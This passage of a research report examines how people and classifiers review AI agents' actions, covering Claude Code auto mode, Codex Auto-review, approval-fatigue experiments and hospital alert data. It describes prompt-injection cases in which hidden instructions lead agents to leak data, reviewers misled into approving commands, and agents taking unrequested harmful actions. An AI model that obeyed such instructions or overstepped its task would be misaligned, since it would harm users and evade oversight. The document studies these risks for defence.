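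The miss rate on overeager actions is uncertain because Anthropic's sample is small and includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. The classifier may do better or worse on dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

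Anthropic later gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after the change. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The extra information may have made the classifier better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but Anthropic gave no new false-alarm rate, so part of the gain could have come from blocking more actions overall.

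*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) cites a report from one customer, the payroll and software company Gusto, that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down. But false alarms alone could explain the figure, because at a rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checks 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. Without knowing how many of the blocks were justified, Gusto can't tell whether the classifier prevented anything.

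### Automatic review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex relies more on limiting where the agent can act. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts its access to files and the network, and needs approval only to act outside those limits. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent decides whether to approve these requests, based partly on what the user asked for and how much harm the action could do.

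Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Of the other 720, the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. The table compares the two systems, using details from OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Auto-review*.

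| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, searching, edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Reviewer sees | User's messages and agent's commands | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of commands |
| Stops after | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 blocks in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Misses on overeager actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

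Codex's test used synthetic cases, so the last row doesn't show that Codex is safer. Claude Code's classifier also did much better on synthetic leaks than on real overeager actions. The two reviewers also receive different information, which may matter more. Codex's reviewer has more context for judging a request, but it also receives text that an attacker might have written. In tests, people and automated attackers misled it into approving commands.

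Claude Code and Codex also limit blocks differently. Claude Code counts blocks over a whole session, so occasional false alarms will reach the limit if the session is long enough. Codex counts only recent refusals within a turn and reacts when their rate is high. That suits long tasks better, but an agent that mixes a few dangerous requests with many harmless ones may never trigger the limit.

When the reviewer refuses an action, a Codex user can approve one retry, but the reviewer may refuse again. For users who get too many harmless requests, OpenAI recommends extending the sandbox to cover routine work rather than teaching the reviewer to approve it. It warns against broad rules, such as one that covers all Python commands.

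Anthropic commissioned a comparison of Claude Code and Codex on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each model. According to Anthropic, none succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. With full access and no reviewer, 19% succeeded against Codex, so automatic review seems to have helped it considerably. The test provides little evidence about auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models even without it. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

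### Pausing when the user stops watching

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could use websites on a person's behalf, but the user had to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email or bank accounts. On these sites, the agent switched to "Watch Mode" and paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* describes a similar pause on some sensitive sites in the company's web browser, Atlas.

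This was passive supervision with a check that someone was there. It could prevent a person from starting a bank transfer and leaving, but it couldn't detect whether someone at the screen was reading it. ChatGPT agent also asked for confirmation before important actions. In OpenAI's tests, it did so 91% of the time when it should have, and in every test that involved a financial transaction. OpenAI considers the 91% figure an underestimate.

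OpenAI has since replaced both products. Its help page for ChatGPT agent states that the agent is no longer available, and *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. The current cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or confirmation of a consequential action such as a payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Codex can use a Mac's applications while the screen is locked, if the owner has enabled this. OpenAI's *Computer Use* still advises people to stay present when a task involves payments, passwords or security settings, but leaves the choice to them.

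OpenAI has therefore stopped requiring users of its browser products to watch entire tasks, and instead requires them to approve selected actions. The system now has to identify which steps need approval. If it classifies a harmful step as routine, the user may not be watching when it happens.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also has some data on outcomes, from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live company database. A second score measured how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

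These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm that the systems detect. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic could remove this problem by reporting harm per session or per action across all use.

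Users also chose their own mode, probably not at random. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. A Nuro engineer does the same before an agent's code reviews go out to colleagues. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes. If many users switch to manual review for risky work, manual sessions contain more opportunities to damage a live database, and could result in more serious harm than auto mode sessions even if people review well.

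The comparison also has smaller weaknesses. It covers only accounts that agreed to share their data, and Anthropic gives percentages without the number of sessions behind them, so outsiders can't calculate the margin of error. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run under the user's standing rules, without a prompt. The result shows that serious harm occurs in sessions under manual approval, but not that moving the same work to auto mode would have prevented more than half of it.

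Researchers could get better evidence from Anthropic's change of default in August by comparing sessions by similar users just before and after it, including people who would never have chosen auto mode themselves. Randomly choosing who got the new default first would have been better still.

### What programmers say about their own reviewing

Company records can't show whether someone read a request before approving it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked programmers and other software practitioners directly. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

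Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. People could choose several answers. In response to another question, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. When asked about attention more generally, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so the wording of the question seems to affect how careful people appear.

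The 47.7% and Anthropic's 97% can both be true, because careful readers would still approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. The 33.6% who said they had become less careful is a more informative figure, because people have no obvious reason to say this if it isn't true. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

About 77% of respondents also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, a user could skim most prompts without missing many dangerous ones. Separate approval rates for harmless and risky commands would help test these self-reports.

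The limits people say they set seem stricter than the settings Anthropic found. Nearly 62% of the survey's respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Yet between a quarter and a half of Claude Code's command-line users had a rule that could let an agent run any Python program, which can usually read any file the user can. These figures come from different groups of people, so they can't show how many people broke their own limits. Some may not have realised how much they were allowing.

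The interviews suggest several reasons why people review requests less carefully over time. One person stopped paying attention because the requests were so similar, which could be habituation or a reasonable judgment that they were harmless. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. A third complained that the agent was supposed to save time, but "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They would benefit more from fewer routine requests, or from deadlines that allowed time to read the important ones, than from a rest break, which might not help any of them.

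Many respondents had moved towards passive supervision. About 69% interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52% check the result at the end and 40% let it run with little monitoring. The last figure suggests that at least some people who stop approving actions do little other supervision, which is relevant to Anthropic's claim that experienced users still watch their agents.

Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts, social media and online communities, including some devoted to AI agents, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Even with a random sample of 107, figures like 33.6% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The survey also relies on memory, and people can't report a dangerous request they approved without noticing.

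Salerno and colleagues warn against systems that learn what to allow from a user's past approvals. If a user approved a command twenty times because she was in a hurry, the system could treat those approvals as a preference and stop asking. Refusals can also be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, it stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one command or any action with the same result.

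## Experiments in which people approve an AI agent's actions

In two experiments from August 2026, researchers planted harmful or unrequested actions among an AI agent's requests and counted how many of those actions people stopped, which usage records and surveys can't measure. In one, professional testers stopped 14% of dangerous commands. In the other, people with no software background stopped about 60% of unrequested actions when every action needed their approval.

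### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester allowed it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier takes over the reviewing, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

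| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they did worst where a second opinion would have been most useful. If a tester had also read everything that auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. At the testers' rate, about 17 of the 20 dangerous actions in the company's week would get through, compared with about two at auto mode's rate.

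People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The flat rate suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise, at least for a classifier. But Anthropic doesn't report randomly assigning session length or the position of the dangerous command. Testers who click through prompts without reading them probably reach their fiftieth sooner, so the group with 50 or more may have contained a larger share of careless people from the start. The rate could then fall even if no individual tester got worse at refusing dangerous commands. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of testers in each group.

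Even if approval fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains few of the misses. If the testers had refused a steady 17% of the commands, they would have refused about 179 instead of 143 and still approved 874. Rest breaks could not have fixed most of the problem, because the testers were already approving most of these commands early in the session.

The study has other weaknesses as a guide to real work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. They may also have lacked the knowledge needed to recognize a wrong command, such as which database holds live customer data. An engineer at her own company would know and care more, so 13.6% may be far too low for her. However, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

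Comparing people and auto mode on the same commands avoids some of these problems, but Anthropic sells auto mode and designed the test. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode each stopped during the study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode can't have achieved its result by blocking everything, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier test. Each tester was shown only one dangerous command, so the results can't distinguish testers who never read the prompts from careful testers who misjudged one.

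### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

Yan studied 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included adding $12 of travel insurance, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Yan compared three ways of giving permission.

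| Arrangement | People | Prompts per person | Time per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| A model selects the prompts | 44 | 10 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

People in the last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They could rule out whole kinds of action before the day began, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 245 unrequested actions in this group, "ask" rules sent 199 back to the user, who approved 133 of them. "Never" rules blocked 31, and "allow" rules let 15 run. Users therefore explicitly approved nine in ten of the unrequested actions that went ahead.

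"Ask" was often a sensible choice, because a "never" rule on spending would have stopped the ride to the airport as well as the unrequested lounge pass. This doesn't explain people's choices about private information. Every action of that kind in the script was unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked only unrequested actions. Only ten of the 35 people chose it, though they couldn't know what was coming. People also sometimes changed their minds when they saw a specific prompt. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked everyone about similar cases. Users in the rules group later received 56 prompts for unrequested actions after answering "never" to the matching question, and they approved 24 of them.

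The rules group also approved a larger share of the unrequested actions it was asked about, 67% compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. When automatic decisions are included, 60% of unrequested actions in the rules group still went ahead, so the difference isn't just because the strictest people chose "never" and received no prompts. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt already protected, but Yan's data can't show why they approved more. The rules group didn't report feeling less in control than the other groups.

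Yan recruited some of the rules group later and did not assign them randomly. Among the people recruited earlier, the rules group's blocking rate was still 25 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action. Its disadvantage against the group with model-selected prompts is less certain and was not statistically significant after Yan's strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

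### Fewer prompts without better decisions

In Yan's experiment, the model that selected prompts allowed eight actions and referred ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%. In the alarm experiments, people responded to more alarms when a larger share of them were real. People with the selected prompts should therefore have refused more, but they refused about six points less. That difference could easily be chance, because the margins of error on Yan's other comparisons were about 12 points either way, though there is no sign of an improvement.

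One likely reason is that participants had little fatigue to relieve. The whole study took them about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts in that time would hardly exhaust anyone. The selected prompts also sounded more like requests for help than warnings, because Yan had told this group that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. The participants in the chemical-plant experiments, by contrast, knew exactly how often their alarm was right.

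Some people may have liked what the assistant proposed. Between 84% and 100% of the people asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, and reading the prompt more carefully would not have made them refuse. Yan counts this approval as a failure because nobody had asked for the call, but a user is entitled to accept unexpected help. When the airport call is excluded, people asked to approve every action blocked 68% of the unrequested actions, and those asked about only selected actions blocked 60%.

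People spent longer on each selected prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8. This is weak evidence of greater care, because the model had removed most of the easy decisions and the harder ones would have taken longer anyway.

### Why the testers missed so much more

The number of prompts explains little of the gap between Anthropic's 14% and Yan's 60%, since the testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Professional experience should have helped the testers, unless they had learned from it to click through prompts.

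Nearly two in five of the approval requests in Yan's simulated day were for unrequested actions, so refusing was a normal part of the job. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 ordinary ones, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The testers also had coding to do, while Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted. People in the simulated flight tasks also missed more failures when they had other work.

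Wording probably mattered too, because people have to work out the consequence of a shell command, while a prompt such as "Read your private messages" states it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from November 2026 that varied the information in the approval prompt while keeping the number of prompts and the share of unsafe requests constant. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer can tell only from the file's history that sending it would break the user's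 instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence linked to its evidence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

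With an ordinary short prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests, even though half of all requests were unsafe and people had no other task. Frequent unsafe requests and undivided attention therefore don't help much if the prompt leaves out the evidence. Between the first row and the last, refusals of unsafe requests rose by 31 percentage points and refusals of legitimate ones by only 6, so people became better at telling the two apart rather than just more cautious.

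Most of that gain came from adding information. The last design, which Hossain and colleagues call a Cumulative Consent Ledger, used only facts already in the log. It quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. After statistical adjustment, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was about 8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. Each design had only 20 users. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger, so a single statement may not be enough to explain a long history.

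None of these experiments varied the base rate, so nobody can yet tell how much of the gap is due to rarity, wording or competing work. Yan's design could help separate these effects. A test with one unrequested action among 60 plainly worded requests, run with and without another task to do, would show how much of the 60% remains.

### Checking that doesn't find the fault

People can also examine an agent's work and still miss errors in it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two failed the tests supplied with the task, and two contained a silent defect, an error the tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

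In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required tests. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

In 23 cases, the programmers made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. The programmers recognised the problem in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by inspecting and editing the code. When they failed to fix a defect, it was therefore most often because they had not thought of the particular way the code could fail, and so had no evidence to interpret.

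Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. They also spent a larger share of the successful sessions not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured its reviewers by clicks, tests or messages could easily misjudge which ones were careful.

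Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers had a habit of treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, which may help explain this.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Learning about the defects they had missed may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, the programmers saw which of their solutions had been wrong, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice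 could also have contributed. Someone who approves a harmful command may never get that feedback, especially if the damage appears weeks later or on someone else's computer.

### Where to put the checkpoints

An agent can also pause after a group of steps for the user to confirm the work so far. More pauses take more of the user's time, but an unnoticed early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the choice of when to pause as a scheduling problem and look for the checkpoints that minimise the total time to finish the task correctly.

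An agent might fill an online shopping cart in eight steps of 20 seconds each and make a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 8, which takes 140 seconds. With a checkpoint after step 4, it redoes only steps 2 to 4, which takes 60 seconds, and the user has a shorter history to search for the mistake. If the mistake comes at step 8, the early checkpoint saves little time, and the user spends time on an extra confirmation.

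Zhou and colleagues' method weighs these outcomes by their probability. For each possible checkpoint, it adds the time to confirm the work, the expected time to find and redo a mistake, and the expected time for the remaining steps. It works backwards from the end of the task, so it has already computed the best plan for the remaining steps when it considers an earlier one. In the shopping task, each step had an 87.5% chance of being right, so the chance of eight correct steps in a row was 34%. A more reliable agent would need fewer checkpoints.

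Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checkpoints reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them to a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced task time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early, made almost no difference when it came in the middle, and increased task time by 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to think about.

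Because the experiment measured time, it can't show whether checkpoints prevent harm. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, which would keep people alert. The method also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they check, and it treats every step before a successful confirmation as correct. If the user overlooks an error at a checkpoint, a later search starts after that checkpoint and misses the error. People can overlook errors even with few distractions, since they failed to identify a mistake in 5 of the 40 trials in the team's preliminary study.

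Redoing a step can fix a mistake in a shopping cart, but it can't unsend an email or restore a deleted file. The agent therefore has to pause before any irreversible action, even when the schedule doesn't recommend a pause there. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions in future.

### Supervising a web agent from a recording

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied passive supervision with 22 people and 16 websites. Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box ticked in advance that shares their data. Participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent, not live sessions. They could pause a recording, or skip the rest of it to show that they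 disagreed with the agent.

Across the 16 designs, people avoided an average of 72% of the manipulations when working alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two.

Much of the improvement may be due to Operator rather than to the people watching it. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On the 11, people supervising it scored between 91% and 100%. On the five it had asked about, they scored between 25% and 82%, averaging 54%. That was still better than the 33% they averaged on the same five when working alone, mainly because they often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions.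 Each score comes from only about 11 people, so the results for individual designs are very uncertain.

Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product it had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." The screen showed the agent's plan beside its actions, and eight people said they switched back and forth between them. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website. A live agent would probably be harder to supervise than a recording, because it can finish an action before the user decides to stop it.

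### Replacing the reviewer or redesigning the work

Anthropic responds to its results by handing routine review to a classifier. Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers caught 13.6%, which is a strong argument for doing so. The programmer Simon Willison, blogging the day after Anthropic published its results, agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists attacks. Yan cites one outside stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

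Willison worries most about malicious instructions that look like ordinary technical advice. In his example, a software package includes instructions for the agent to download model files before running the tests, but the download program also sends out all the data it can find. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would protect against mistakes by both the classifier and the user.

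Mitchell and colleagues want companies to redesign the work so that people can judge it properly. They argue that long periods of supervising agents weaken the attention and skill that supervision requires, so people are least prepared when they most need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a danger specific to AI systems, which is that agents trained on tired reviewers' approvals may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve.

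Their proposals include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, asking them what assumption an approval rests on, and letting them review related actions together. They also propose that employers schedule breaks, stop rewarding reviewers for volume and avoid appointing people who benefit from approving the output. The experiments support some of these proposals. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that reviewers need help working out what could be wrong, and asking them about assumptions might provide it. A separate reviewer would not have to do other work at the same time, as the testers did, but might know less about the project. Breaks have weaker support, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

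Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. The programmers with more experience of agents fixed no more silent defects than the others, which supports this argument. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that better tools will solve the problem, arguing that no interface can make up for exhausting sessions or a reviewer without the right skills. They concede that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that employers could misuse records of how carefully people review.

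A larger difficulty is the time that approval takes. According to Anthropic, approval prompts can require hundreds of security decisions a day. People took 33 seconds with the consent ledger, and at that rate 100 requests would take 55 minutes. Such prompts would be practical for a company only if something else had already dealt with most of the requests. Mitchell and colleagues accept this in part, because they propose automatic checks for whatever doesn't require judgment, as well as limits on what an agent may do without approval. The ledger also needs automation, since a program has to trace where the data came from. In tests without people, the program that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

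The two sides therefore differ most over what to do with an action the software has flagged. Yan's model flagged all seven unrequested actions and three of the 11 requested ones, so blocking everything it flagged would have stopped those three useful actions too. Asking people instead let through 97% of the requested actions but also 46% of the unrequested ones, which may be an acceptable trade-off for something as minor as a lounge pass.

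Asking users to approve dangerous commands would be a poor safeguard. If Anthropic had sent the testers all 937 commands that auto mode blocked, and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have approved 800. Anthropic avoids this problem for some actions. Auto mode should never approve sending code or secrets outside the company, even at the user's request, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Either option takes more deliberate effort than clicking "allow", similar to the friction that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

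Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand relies on people doing much better than the testers did. That is possible if requests are few, the prompts explain the consequences and the reviewer's own work is at stake. Anthropic compared auto mode with people reading ordinary prompts, while Hossain and colleagues tested better prompts in an experiment where every second request was dangerous. Testing the better prompts on professionals who see one dangerous request in several hundred would show whether redesigned review can work under the conditions a company would face.

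## Alert records from hospitals and security teams

Nurses, doctors and security analysts have dealt for years with long runs of mostly harmless alerts, which testers in Anthropic's study faced for a single session. Hospital and security team records cover millions of alerts but seldom show whether dismissing an alert was right or whether it harmed anyone.

### Monitors in intensive care

A bedside monitor raises an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing or oxygen level goes outside preset limits. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking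 after two patients would have heard one about every four minutes.

Four nurse researchers compared 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms with the stored recordings and judged 89% of them false.

| Alarm | Number | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (heart quivers instead of pumping) | 158 | 107 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 260 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast run of abnormal beats) | 3,861 | 502 | 87% |
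| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 272 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (abnormal beats at an ordinary rate) | 4,361 | 224 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow abnormal beats) | 1,260 | 40 | 97% |

The 89% figure is based on only about 3% of the audible alarms. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the recording leads, produced 45% of the alarms that the researchers checked. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives a range of 86% to 99.5% from research on monitors.

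A true alarm may not require action either. Treatment guidelines recommend drugs for ventricular tachycardia in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Only 12 of those episodes lasted that long, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who responded to every ventricular tachycardia alarm would have found such an emergency about once in 300 alarms.

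Some of the unnecessary alarms came from thresholds that didn't suit the patient. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The hospital's standard limit was 130, so small fluctuations repeatedly pushed the rate above it. The monitor raised 15,433 alarms for the fast heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, a total of 211 an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and made the irregular-rhythm alarm silent. Staff often left such settings unchanged. Only a third of the patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker mode switched on, although without it the monitor can misclassify a paced heartbeat as a dangerous one.

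These records don't show how the nurses responded, so they measure the conditions for alert fatigue rather than the fatigue itself. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers still lack good evidence on how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, and have not agreed on how to measure it. However, many reports describe staff giving up on alarms. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review from March 2026, 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerting reported mostly negative effects, and in some of them staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

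### Drug warnings that doctors override

With prescribing software, the doctor proposes an action and the software checks it, which reverses the roles of an engineer and her agent. The software warns the doctor if the drug might interact with another one or if the patient is allergic to it, and the doctor can override the warning. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. In the paper's own data, from a network of clinics in and around New York City, the software issued 326,203 drug warnings between January 2010 and June 2013, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

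An override rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate. Ancker and colleagues write that overrides are frequently justified because doctors have information about their patients that the software lacks. The researchers could not estimate how often overrides were justified, because someone with medical training would have had to read the patient's record for each warning.

In a smaller study of the blood thinner warfarin, which Ancker and colleagues cite, reviewers read the records to identify inappropriate overrides and looked for what these had in common. The only factor they found was the number of noncritical alerts that had arrived at the same time. This is more worrying than a high override rate because it links unimportant alerts to wrong decisions about important ones. But it is only a correlation, since patients who set off many alerts at once may also be harder to treat.

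### Repeated reminders and busy clinicians

The New York clinics' software also showed 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of these, which was enough for Ancker and colleagues to compare two explanations of alert fatigue. One was that clinicians had too much to sort through, in which case acceptance should be lower among those with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. The other was that clinicians were getting used to the alerts, in which case acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then decline.

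Among 112 clinicians, acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Acceptance did not vary with the number of visits a clinician handled in a year.

A limit on clinicians' time would produce much the same 30% drop as a steep loss of attention. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted 19% of them, or about 0.6 per visit. With one more reminder, acceptance would drop to about 14% of 4.2, also about 0.6. A doctor who has time to arrange only one extra test or vaccination during a short appointment will accept a smaller share when the software suggests more of them, even if she reads every suggestion.

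Repeated alerts are easier to interpret. They made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings that clinicians received. Clinicians who had overridden a drug warning once overrode 99.9% of its repeats. They had presumably already decided that the patient should have the drug, so these overrides are closer to reasonable discounting than to tiredness.

The finding about workload is weaker than it sounds because visits per year mostly reflect how many days someone works. A doctor who works four days a week sees twice as many patients as one who works two, but she isn't necessarily more tired on any given afternoon. To test for tiredness, researchers would need to compare acceptance at different times of day or after different numbers of patients, as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did with mammogram readers.

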